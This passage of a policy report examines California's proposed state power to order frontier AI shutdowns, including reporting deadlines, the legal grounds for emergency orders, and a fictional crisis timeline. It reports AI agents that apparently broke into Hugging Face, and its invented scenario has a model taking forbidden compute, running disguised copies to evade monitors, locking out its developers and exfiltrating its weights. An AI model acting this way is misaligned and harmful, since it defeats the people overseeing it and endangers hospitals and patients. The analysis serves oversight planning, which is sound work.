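The condition makes the state a backstop. It would probably not have been met in July 2026, because OpenAI ended its hacking tests soon after it investigated what its agents were doing. OpenAI's main failure was not knowing earlier, and no official can order a company to stop an attack that neither has noticed. Shutdown authority therefore depends heavily on the report's other proposals, especially testing and faster reporting.

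It is also unclear who would issue the order. The Governor of California's announcement gives the authority to "the state", and CalMatters refers to "state officials". The governor already has broad emergency powers and answers to voters, but may be hard to reach at night. Cal OES works around the clock, but would need advice from AI specialists. GovOps will know the verification organizations well because it licenses them, but it has little experience with emergencies. The Attorney General would be an awkward choice because that office might later have to defend the order in court.

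### Faster and broader incident reports

Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, or within 24 hours if a catastrophic risk was imminent. The shorter deadline would help most with early warnings. On 5 July 2026, for example, OpenAI staff found that someone had taken over one of the company's internal services. If that had counted as an incident, a 48-hour deadline would have fallen on 7 July, the day OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.

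SB 53 already sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting an imminent danger to even one person, which falls far short of a catastrophic risk. If the proposed 24-hour rule replaced this deadline, a developer might have longer to report a danger to a few people than it has now. Legislators could avoid this by keeping both rules.

The proposal would also require developers to report attempts to steal model weights, even if nobody was hurt. SB 53 currently covers a successful theft only if it leads to death or injury. Reports of attempts can be useful because a group that fails to break into one developer may soon try another. But large technology companies face attempted break-ins all the time, and most are crude. Without a minimum level of seriousness, Cal OES could receive a large number of reports about minor attempts, such as suspicious emails.

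GovOps also wants to extend SB 53's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. This could bring in reports, including from outside testers, that a company's managers would rather not file.

### A standby power to limit automated AI research

The governor's announcement defines recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor without human input. If each new model helped build the next one faster, people might have less and less time to test a model before its successor arrived. GovOps recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. It also recommends giving the state the power to cap such work, to be used only once the danger seemed serious enough.

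A cap is preventive, while a shutdown order would apply to a model that had already become dangerous. A cap would also be harder to define. An engineer who asks a model to fix a bug in the software that trains the next model is automating a small piece of AI research, and developers do a great deal of this work. Computing power can be measured, but a developer would have some freedom in how it labeled each job, so officials would probably need the verification organizations to check the figures.

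### Comparison with the two earlier measures

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | GovOps proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | Not required | Required, with a demonstration for large systems |
| Conditions for a shutdown | Developer's own protocol | None, unless the developer includes them in its framework | Protocol with several levels, plus a state order in an emergency |
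| State's role in a shutdown | Attorney General asks a court for an injunction | None | State orders first, court reviews afterward |
| Outside checks | Annual audit from 2026 | None required | Testing during training, development and deployment |
| Usual reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Urgent reporting deadline | None | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk |
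| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or injury | Attempts reportable without any injury |
| Automated AI research | No specific rule | Summaries of risk from internal use | Disclosure of computing used, and a standby power to cap it |

The proposal is stricter than SB 1047 in most of these respects, and the largest change is in the state's role.

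### Reception

Safety groups were enthusiastic about the report. Newsroom America reported that Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it excellent and praised its detailed guidance on emergency shutdown powers. He also said it included a ban on recursive self-improvement, though the governor's announcement refers only to a power to cap it. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on frontier AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session of the Legislature or use his existing powers. Jay Shooster of Citizen Safe AI said Newsom might become "one of the most important people in history" if the recommendations became law.

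The article drew on two releases from the governor's side, so, unsurprisingly, everyone it quotes is supportive. Members of the panel also praised the work. Reich complained that a frontier developer's cafeteria currently gets more oversight than its models.

Anthropic was more measured. Its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who had co-led Newsom's earlier expert group, was encouraged that the report advanced discussion of issues such as independent evaluation.

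The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, had already opposed SB 813 and AB 1405, arguing that California was creating its own auditing and standards system while national and international standards were still developing. This objection applies more strongly to the GovOps report, which would have the state set safety standards itself. GovOps proposes that the state's standards refer to national and international ones, which would reduce the problem if those were good enough to use.

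Governor-elect Becerra promised early legislation to provide "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". He argued that companies should not grade their own safety. Bengio had made a similar argument in defending SB 1047.

### Whether officials could judge an emergency in time

A developer will nearly always know more about its model than the state does. During a fast-moving incident, officials might have only an hour or two to decide whether to order a shutdown, using information from the company they may overrule. They could wait for proof and order the shutdown too late, or respond to a false alarm and cut off a model that hospitals and banks rely on.

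Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for companies' risk managers, makes part of this objection when it points out that "emergency" is a matter of judgment and cannot be measured. The same is true of "serious and immediate danger", the test in the SAFE AI Act, a federal bill that three members of Congress outlined on 19 November. The article relied on summaries of the California proposal, so it may underestimate the guidance that Bullock praised, though even good guidance cannot remove the need for judgment.

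One reply is to agree in advance on what would trigger a shutdown, as nuclear plant operators do. Bureau of AI advises companies to use observable events as warning signs, such as a model acting outside its test environment, and to name a decision-maker and a deputy. The state could do the same.

Another reply is that officials could sometimes act without predicting a disaster. They could ask the developer to show that it had found and stopped every copy of the model involved in an attack. If the developer could not do so by a set deadline, that would be good evidence that it had lost control of the model. A verification organization already working inside the lab could check the developer's answer.

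Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for legislators, who may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. A temporary shutdown is easier to correct than a bad law. Restarting a model should usually take less time than cleaning up after one that has spread through outside networks, but it would not undo harm to patients whose hospital lost a vital system during the shutdown.

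These replies are fairly convincing when the evidence is clear and a developer is stalling. They are weaker when the developer is confused about what is happening, which may be common. In that case, officials would probably do better to order a limited step first, such as cutting the model off from the internet.

### Whether a government could abuse the power

Civil-liberties advocates often worry that governments will use emergency powers for unrelated purposes. A governor could threaten to shut down a model because its developer had funded an opponent, or because the governor disliked the model's answers. The threat alone might be enough to make a large developer comply, since a shutdown could cost it many millions of dollars in a day.

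A government order can also have much wider effects than officials intended. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order on foreign nationals led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. That order was not meant to contain a runaway model, but it shows how quickly a few officials can cut off a service that people in many countries use.

The GovOps proposal contains two protections. The state could act only when a developer could not or would not contain the danger, so a company plainly in control of its model would have a strong case against an order. A court could also overturn the order, but it would be in effect while the judge considered it, and a company might agree to a governor's demands instead of waiting.

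Legislators could reduce this risk without making the power useless. An order could expire after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extended it. The law could require the official to give written reasons and cite evidence from someone outside the governor's office, such as a verification organization. It could also prohibit orders based on the opinions a model expresses. None of these limits would add much delay at the start, when speed matters most.

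Newsom is unlikely to hold the power, since he leaves office in January. But he attacked President Trump when he released the report in Washington, and CalMatters noted that many people expect him to run for president. AI safety has become a campaign issue, which is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to an elected politician.

Officials might also be too reluctant to use the power, because shutting down a popular model over a false alarm would anger businesses, while they may never have to explain a decision to wait. Clear triggers would make the power harder to abuse and its use easier to justify.

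### The bills introduced in December 2026

None of the GovOps recommendations had become law by early December 2026. The new legislative session opened on 7 December, and legislators introduced several bills that overlap with the report.

Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Bonta presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would set "speed limits" for AI, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*. The bill would cap the share of computing power that leading developers can devote to recursive self-improvement, and make them wait before using a new model to train others. Cal OES would adjust both limits every quarter, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Becker said the bill would cover the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them. Developers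 would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety and new capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports.

If AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems, Cal OES could also delay the internal use of new models or make developers devote part of their computing power to reducing risks, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). This goes beyond GovOps' standby power, because some limits would apply from the start. It would also give an emergency office a highly technical job that it has never done.

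Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, introduced one measure to temporarily pause recursive self-improvement and another on continuous oversight by outside evaluators. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described a package that would also ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI.

The Assure Act, which may be one of McNerney's measures, seems to be the bill closest to the proposed shutdown authority. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the act would put outside auditors inside major AI companies and expand the state's rules to cover more companies and more of the development process. *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the act would also let state officials halt the training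 of a model in an emergency.

The power to stop training is narrower than the power to shut down a model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, and a power limited to training might not have covered that case. The bill's full text may go further than these early summaries suggest, and legislators have months to amend it.

Becerra takes office in January, but an ordinary bill he signed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. A special session, as AVERI suggested, could be faster, because laws passed in one take effect on the 91st day after it ends. Even then, the verification organizations might not be ready, since GovOps has until May 2027 just to publish the licensing procedures.

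## Whether California could lawfully order a shutdown

If a model became dangerous before a new shutdown law took effect, California would have to use powers meant for other purposes. The governor could order a shutdown under the state's emergency law, or the Attorney General could ask a judge to order one.

### The governor's emergency powers

The *California Emergency Services Act* (1970) allows the governor to proclaim a state of emergency when a disaster or "extreme peril" threatens people and property in the state. The Act's examples include fire, flood, epidemic and riot, and *Senate Bill No. 532* (2018) added cyberterrorism.

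The Act does not define cyberterrorism. Terrorism usually means people pursuing a political aim, so a developer could argue that the word does not cover a model breaking into hospital systems by itself. This probably would not matter, because the list of examples ends with "other conditions" and excludes only labor disputes and war, which has its own category. In 2008, a state appeals court upheld a proclamation of emergency over prison overcrowding, which resembles a natural disaster even less than such a break-in does.

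The requirement on the scale of the danger is harder to meet. The danger must be, or be likely to become, too great for any single city or county to control, and it must require the combined forces of a wider region. An agent disabling hospitals in several counties would probably qualify. The Hugging Face break-in almost certainly would not have qualified, because it harmed one company's systems and put nobody in extreme peril.

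After a proclamation, the governor's written orders take effect immediately and have the force of law until the emergency ends. The governor can also "commandeer or utilize" private property or personnel if the state pays their reasonable value. In theory, the state could take over a data center and switch it off, or make a developer's engineers do it. But this power seems intended for things the state needs to use, such as trucks and hotels, and a large data center could cost the state a great deal. The Act forbids commandeering newspapers and broadcasters, but that exception does not mention websites or software.

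Section 8627 of the Act is a better basis for a shutdown order. It lets the governor exercise "all police power vested in the state" within the emergency area. Police power is a state's general authority to protect health and safety. Newsom cited this section in his March 2020 stay-at-home order, and in 2021 a state appeals court held that the Act lets a governor make new rules as well as suspend old ones. In 2022, another panel rejected compensation claims by San Diego restaurants and gyms that pandemic orders had closed. An order to stop a model would therefore probably cost the state less than commandeering the machines.

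The governor could therefore plausibly order a San Francisco developer to stop running a particular model during a serious attack. No governor seems to have tried this. A developer could object that a law about coordinating disaster relief does not let the governor switch off one company's product, though the pandemic cases weaken that objection.

Violating an emergency order is only a misdemeanor, with a maximum of six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The fine would matter little to a large developer, although its executives might worry about jail. If a company refused to comply, the state would probably have to ask a court to enforce the order.

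California could make this power more useful without a new law. The Act calls for preparing emergency orders in advance "whenever practicable" and lets the governor survey private facilities and order test exercises. Cal OES could draft a shutdown order now, leaving blanks for the model and the company, and find out who at each developer would receive it.

### An emergency court order

The Attorney General could instead ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant before a full hearing. SB 53 would be a poor basis for that request because its enforcement section does not mention injunctions. The Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which Bonta used to sue OpenAI in November 2026, both allow injunctions.

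California courts normally require the party asking for a restraining order to notify the other side by 10 a.m. on the court day before the hearing, but a judge can accept shorter notice in exceptional circumstances. If the judge grants the order, the court must usually hold a hearing on a longer injunction within 15 days, or 22 days for good cause.

California's lawyers can move quickly. On 5 January 2026, the Trump administration froze more than $10 billion in childcare and family assistance funding for five states. California sued on 8 January and obtained a restraining order the next day and an injunction in February, according to the California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill X1-1 Annual Report 2026* (2026).

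An AI case would probably take longer to prepare. Everyone could see that the funding had stopped, but the evidence that a model is dangerous may be in logs that only its developer holds. The Attorney General might get an order in one to three days with a cooperative victim and clear evidence, but it could take weeks without them. Bonta's suit against OpenAI, which did not need to be filed quickly, came four months after the break-in.

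The judge would weigh the state's chance of winning and the harm to each side. When a law expressly allows the government to seek an injunction and the government will probably win, California courts presume that the public's interest outweighs the defendant's, unless the defendant shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. A developer facing the loss of its main product could probably show this, so the judge would have to compare the two harms.

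The wording of the order may also affect whether it stays in force during an appeal. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires the defendant to do something, but not one that only prohibits something. A developer would argue that shutting down a running model is an action, so the Attorney General would do better to ask for a ban on running the model. A court might still treat that ban as an order to act.

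Four nonprofits have already sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they want a California judge to prohibit the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from directing research into such systems. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster before it happened. The Attorney General has an easier task than the nonprofits because private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, a requirement that does not apply to the Attorney General, and because an attack in progress is much easier to prove than a future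 one.

Colgan and colleagues write that the legal powers to force network companies to disconnect a site are "ill-suited, untested, or both". They also criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

### Due process: acting first and holding a hearing later

The US Constitution prohibits states from taking property without due process of law, which normally requires a hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court has long made an exception for emergencies.

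In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten. The warehouse refused, and the city blocked its deliveries. The Supreme Court held that a city could seize and destroy dangerous food without a prior hearing, because people might eat it during the hearing. The owner could sue afterward, and the officials would then have to prove that the food had been bad.

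*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) involved something closer to a shutdown order. A federal law required inspectors to halt surface mining immediately if it posed an imminent danger to the public. A mine's owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and the order expired after 30 days unless officials held a hearing. The Court upheld these provisions, partly because the law set fairly specific standards for when inspectors could act.

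A developer's best argument is that these cases involved dangers an inspector could see or smell. Officials ordering a shutdown might be relying on disputed logs and a prediction about what a model will do next, so they are more likely to be wrong. A mistake could also cost the company and its customers far more than 47 barrels of poultry were worth.

The state could answer that a model can do much more damage before a hearing than bad poultry can, and that a shutdown is easier to reverse than the destruction of food. In *Hodel*, the Court also accepted that inspectors would sometimes make mistakes.

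The general rule is well settled, so a law like the one GovOps proposes would probably be upheld if it defined the danger clearly and guaranteed a hearing within days. An order under the Emergency Services Act would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because the Act sets no standards for AI and no date for a hearing. The developer could still sue at once, and a judge might suspend the order within a day or two.

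Customers probably have no right to a hearing of their own. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that nursing home residents were not entitled to one when the government stopped funding their home, because the decision affected them only indirectly. A hospital that relied on a model would be in much the same position.

### Speech

A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are speech and that shutting it down is a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. American courts rarely allow prior restraints. An order to stop a popular model would also take away a tool that millions of people use, almost always lawfully, to write and find information.

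The state's best reply is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York officials wanted to close an adult bookstore because people were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent this, because the officials were acting against prostitution and would have closed any other business for the same reason. If California shut down a model because it was breaking into hospital networks, the state would likewise be acting against the break-ins, regardless of what else the model wrote.

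This reply is weaker if the danger comes from what the model tells people, such as how to make a pathogen, because the state would then be objecting to the content of the answers. The state would probably have to show that a narrower step, such as blocking those answers, would not work. A law specific to AI models is also easier to challenge than a general nuisance law, because *Arcara* left room for stricter review of laws that single out expressive activity.

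Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a model's output. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

A more recent case in Minnesota has not resolved the question either. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026 over a state ban on AI tools that create realistic nude images of people, and the federal Justice Department supported the company (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused a restraining order two days after xAI asked for one, and refused a longer injunction in September. The main reasons were that xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, so the decision gives little indication of how courts will treat claims that AI output is speech.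 xAI has appealed.

Free speech protection is probably the least settled limit on a shutdown order. But a developer whose model is attacking hospitals would have a weak claim, and judges may prefer to decide the case without ruling on whether AI models produce speech.

### Users and servers in other states

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred that a state may not burden that trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject.

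If California ordered a model shut down everywhere, a business in Ohio that used it would lose it because of a decision by officials nobody in Ohio elected. Courts have limited California's power over business in other states before. In 2015, the federal appeals court that covers California struck down a state requirement to pay artists royalties when their work was resold outside California.

Supporters of a shutdown power could cite *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban and rejected the argument that a state law is almost always invalid if it has large effects elsewhere. Courts may still weigh a law's burden on interstate trade against its benefit to the state, but protecting California hospitals from an attack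 would be a considerable benefit.

So the strength of California's position depends on whom it orders to do what:

- Ordering a developer to stop serving customers in California should be fairly safe, but would not stop an agent in Oregon from attacking a hospital in Fresno.
- Ordering a San Francisco developer to stop its model everywhere is more open to challenge, although the company and many of its engineers are in the state.
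- Ordering a Virginia data center or utility to act would be very hard to defend unless it also had substantial business in California.

The governor's emergency powers apply only within the area named in the proclamation, which cannot extend beyond the state. A California court can order a company within its jurisdiction to act outside the state, and can punish it for refusing. But courts in other states generally do not have to enforce a temporary order from California. After *Ross*, a shutdown order is unlikely to be struck down just because it affects other states, but courts have not settled how far one state can go in stopping a nationwide online service.

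### Federal preemption

Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. In late 2026, no federal law expressly prevented California from ordering a shutdown, although the Trump administration had opposed state AI regulation for a year.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not cancel any of these laws, because a president generally needs authority from Congress to override state law. California had enacted more AI laws than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). States kept passing them after the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

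The administration has directed much of its effort at other kinds of rules. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, described a July proposal that singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado had already repealed. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the White House signed a voluntary accord with AI companies in September and that the vice president praised working with them rather than regulating them. Because the accord is voluntary, it does not override state law either.

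Nobody seems to have challenged SB 53 in court by early December 2026. The closest California case concerns a different law, which requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. A district court denied xAI an injunction against that law, and California has asked the federal appeals court to uphold the decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Companies have had little reason to challenge SB 53, since complying costs them little and both Anthropic and OpenAI have supported it or asked to strengthen it. A shutdown order would give a developer a much stronger reason to sue.

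Congress could override any authority California has to order a shutdown. A bipartisan House draft bill from June 2026 would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

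That wording would probably have blocked a state law for halting model training, but it might not have blocked an order to stop using a finished model. It would probably not have affected California's older powers under the Emergency Services Act and nuisance law, because neither targets AI.

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan backed the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and risk assessments. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that one aim is to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. The bill overlaps heavily with SB 53 but does not cover shutdowns. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam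 wanted to add rules on containing models. Such rules could make the bill more useful in an emergency, but also more likely to conflict with a California shutdown law.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. The Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

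Even without a new statute, the federal government could argue that frontier AI is a national security matter and that one state should not be able to shut down a model the whole country relies on. In 2003, the Supreme Court struck down a California insurance law because it interfered with the president's foreign policy. California could reply that protecting people from immediate physical danger is one of a state's oldest functions, and that courts usually expect Congress to be clear if it wants to remove that function.

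California's legal position would be weakest if federal agencies were using the model. A state cannot directly regulate the federal government's operations, although it can often apply general laws to federal contractors. If a shutdown order cut off a military system, the Justice Department would probably sue the same day. California could reduce this risk by exempting copies that run only for federal agencies, but those copies might also be attacking people.

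## Both laws in a crisis that unfolds in hours

Even if a shutdown order is lawful, someone has to issue it while a shutdown is still possible. SB 1047, SB 53 and the GovOps proposal set different deadlines and give different people the power to decide. Applying all three to the same events shows how much those differences matter.

### An invented scenario

The following events are fictional. A large California developer uses an unreleased frontier model to design and run AI experiments in its own data center.

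- Hour 0, 9 p.m. on a Thursday: the model gives itself access to chips it is not allowed to use. It starts extra copies of itself there, under names that look like ordinary experiments.
- Hour 6: a monitoring tool alerts the staff on call. They pause one agent and cancel its passwords, but miss the other copies.
- Hour 24: the other copies have broken into a company that stores patient records for hospitals in four counties, and the records are offline. The records company traces the attack and calls the developer. The developer's managers choose to remove the copies one at a time, because halting the whole cluster would interrupt their largest training run.
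- Hour 48: some copies are still running. The developer learns that a patient is seriously ill after getting the wrong drug.
- Hour 72: the developer gives up the search and shuts down the cluster, which ends the attack.

A six-hour detection delay is optimistic compared with July 2026, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in a week after the attack ended. But six hours seems plausible for a developer that has since improved its monitoring, as OpenAI says it has. The incomplete response at hour 6 also has a precedent, since OpenAI's agents were back on the internet three days after the company revoked their credentials.

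The GovOps proposal is not yet a bill, so the comparison needs a few more assumptions. The new definition of a critical safety incident covers a model that copies itself without permission, even if nobody is hurt. After receiving a report, officials take two hours to decide on a shutdown, and engineers take another hour to carry it out. The developer behaves the same way under all three measures except where the law requires otherwise.

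### The response under each measure

| Time | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | GovOps proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hour 0 | Nobody knows. The developer must already be able to shut the model down | Nobody knows. The developer need not have a shutdown capability | Nobody knows. The developer must have demonstrated a shutdown |
| Hour 6 | The developer decides, under its own protocol, and can stop every copy | The developer decides, and can stop every copy if it has built a way to | The developer decides, under a verified protocol, and can stop every copy |
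| Hour 24 | The developer decides. The Attorney General can ask a court for an order, if anyone has called | The developer decides. It must notify an authority by hour 48, but only if the deception clause applies | The developer decides first. The state can order a shutdown if it knows of the danger and the developer fails to contain it |
| Hour 48 | The developer decides. No report is due yet | The developer decides. Because of the injury, it must notify an authority by hour 72 | The state must know by now, and can order the developer to stop every copy |
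| Hour 72 | The developer ends the attack. Its report to the Attorney General is due at hour 78 | The developer ends the attack. An authority must know by now, but Cal OES need not | The attack has been over since about hour 51 |
| Day 15 | The Attorney General has the report and can sue | The report to Cal OES is due on day 17 | A court can review the order |

The best chance to stop the attack comes at hour 6, when every copy is still on the developer's machines and no outsider has suffered harm. A full shutdown then would end the incident by about hour 7.

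SB 1047 might have forced that shutdown. If the developer's protocol had listed unauthorized copies as a condition for a full shutdown, the developer would have had to stop the model, and the hospitals would have kept their records. With narrower conditions, the developer could have paused one agent and kept the model running. Under SB 53, the outcome would likewise depend on the shutdown conditions, if any, in the developer's framework.

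Under the GovOps proposal, someone outside the company would check the protocol. The Governor of California describes "verified risk-containment protocols". A verifier could object to weak conditions months before an emergency, which in this scenario could do more good than the state's power to order a shutdown. However, verifiers would have little to compare a protocol with. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that developers' published frameworks do not share a consistent approach to escalating risks, and that there are no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

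By hour 24, a shutdown can prevent further damage but cannot bring the records back. Under all three measures, the developer still decides whether to shut down, and it has a commercial reason to avoid a complete stop. SB 1047's shutdown capability might have helped, because a tool that stopped one model without affecting the rest of the cluster would have removed the managers' reason for going slowly. However, a tool that relied on a list of known jobs could miss copies running under false names.

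The hospitals would probably call their county emergency managers, so the state may well hear about the outage that evening. Officials would know that patient records were offline, but might not know that an AI model was responsible unless the records company told them. If it did, existing law would probably let the governor proclaim a state of emergency, because the danger extends over four counties, and order the developer to stop the model.

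The reporting deadlines are less helpful. SB 1047's 72-hour reporting period would have started at hour 6 at the earliest, so the report would have been due at hour 78, six hours after the attack ended. If the developer had reasonably concluded that only the attack on the hospitals' records was serious enough to count, it would have had until hour 96. The Attorney General would then have had to get a restraining order from a judge, which might have taken another day or more even if the judge acted quickly.

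SB 53's urgent deadline depends on how the developer reads the deception clause. The copies ran under misleading names, which looks like an attempt to avoid monitoring, but the developer could argue that this did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk. In that case, its duty to report begins with the injury, and it has until hour 72 to notify an authority, even though it has known since hour 24 that patients were in danger.

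Under the GovOps proposal, the ordinary 48-hour deadline would fall at hour 54, counting from the first alert. The developer would have to tell the state by hour 48 if the situation at hour 24 counted as an imminent catastrophic risk, or if legislators also kept SB 53's existing rule on imminent injuries. An order at hour 50 would end the attack an hour later, 21 hours sooner than the developer did on its own, but too late to help the patient who got the wrong drug.

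In this scenario, detection fails first, even with a working monitor. The on-call staff find one agent and believe they have found the whole problem. The developer's slow response at hour 24 then makes things worse.

### If the company is slow to admit the problem

Suppose the managers dispute the records company's evidence and don't accept that their model is responsible until hour 120, on Tuesday night. The attack continues until then.

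SB 1047 would have dealt with this delay better than SB 53. The call at hour 24 probably gave the developer enough reason to believe an incident had occurred, so its report would have been due at hour 96, a day before the managers changed their minds. If the developer had missed that deadline, the Attorney General could later have argued that it broke the law, but might not have known about the attack in time to stop it.

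Under SB 53, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only at hour 120. The urgent notice would then be due at hour 144, and the report to Cal OES on day 20. The GovOps proposal would shorten the deadline for the report, but the initial delay would remain if the new law also counted from discovery.

A state power to order a shutdown is most useful in this version. Suppose the records company also calls Cal OES at hour 24. Officials could give the developer six hours to show that none of its models was involved. If it could not, and officials took two hours to decide on a shutdown and engineers took one to carry it out, the attack would end around hour 33.

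Notification fails first in this case because the company's managers neither accept the evidence it has nor pass it on. The records company can bypass them and contact the state directly, but only if it knows whom to call and someone answers on a Friday night.

### If the model runs on a rented cloud in another state

Now suppose the developer rents its machines from a cloud company in Nevada, and the model has changed the account settings so that the developer's staff can no longer log in. The developer knows about the attack and wants to stop it, but only the cloud company can.

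Under SB 1047, a cloud company would have had to be able to shut down a customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model. The rule would probably have covered a research cluster of this size, if California could have enforced it in Nevada. SB 53 has no such requirement, but most cloud companies can end a customer's programs anyway, and the developer could ask them to do so without a government order.

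The developer would need to prove to the cloud company who was calling. A model that controls the developer's account might also be able to send messages from it, including one asking the cloud company to ignore the shutdown request. The two companies could agree in advance on named contacts and a way to confirm a request by telephone. Otherwise, the cloud company might reasonably hesitate for hours before disconnecting a major customer.

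Feldgoise and colleagues also advise asking how anyone will verify that a shutdown has worked. In this case, the developer knows what its model looks like but cannot see the machines, and the cloud company that can see them may not know which programs contain the model. The safest course is to stop everything the developer rents, which would also stop its training run.

An order under the GovOps proposal would achieve nothing if it applied only to the developer, because the developer is already trying to comply. California could probably order a cloud company that does a lot of business in the state to act, but a smaller Nevada firm might refuse and leave the courts to decide.

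In this version, action is the first step to fail. The state border causes little trouble if the two companies cooperate, but a lot if the cloud company will not act without a court order it considers valid.

### If a copy of the weights has left the company

In this version, one of the copies sends the model's weights to a rented server abroad at hour 20. If the weights fill a terabyte, a fairly ordinary connection of one gigabit per second could carry them in a little over two hours, so the transfer would finish before the records company called.

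From then on, shutting down the developer's cluster cannot end the danger. Neither SB 1047's shutdown capability nor an order under the GovOps proposal would stop the copy abroad, because nobody in California can find the server to switch it off. RAND warns that containment measures may not work if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

Action therefore fails first under all three measures, and only a full shutdown at hour 6 would have prevented the problem.

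Quick notification helps more in this case because others might be able to find the copy. Running a frontier model can take as much as a rack of advanced chips, so hosting companies could look for new customers who had rented that much computing power since Friday. Police could ask foreign authorities to seize the server. SB 1047 would probably have required a report on the escape, but SB 53 would require one only if the escape led to an injury. The GovOps proposal would cover attempted theft, though legislators would have to specify that this includes a model taking its own weights.

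Even with an early report, Cal OES would have trouble warning hosting companies, especially foreign ones.

### Dependence on the developer to detect the event

All three measures depend on the developer to detect the event. Their reporting deadlines start when the developer knows something about it, and none sets a time limit for finding out. A developer with poor monitoring could fail to notice a model attacking other companies for a month and still report on time.

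Developers other than OpenAI also need better monitoring. The California governor's announcement mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Mehta (2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in exposed deep flaws in frontier developers' security practices and in AI regulation.

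Independent testing under the GovOps proposal would reduce this dependence somewhat, but an evaluator may not still be watching a model days after testing it. RAND also notes that models may behave differently in tests than elsewhere.

Lawsuits give developers another reason to improve their monitoring. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) accuses OpenAI of developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. If the state wins, other developers will probably monitor their models more closely. But such a lawsuit comes too late to help with the incident that prompted it.

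Victims are the most promising alternative, as Hugging Face showed in July. California's AI cyber defense program is also meant to help local governments and critical infrastructure operators detect attacks, according to Law360's *Calif. Unveils Novel AI Cyber Defense Plan For Critical Assets*. A hospital or water company in the program might notice an attacking agent days before the agent's developer does.

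If the victim did not know whose model was responsible, Cal OES could call each frontier developer and ask it to check for matching activity. With so few developers, this might take an hour if the office had the right telephone numbers. The office would not need a new law to make the calls, but it would depend on the developers to answer honestly.

### A crisis without an incident

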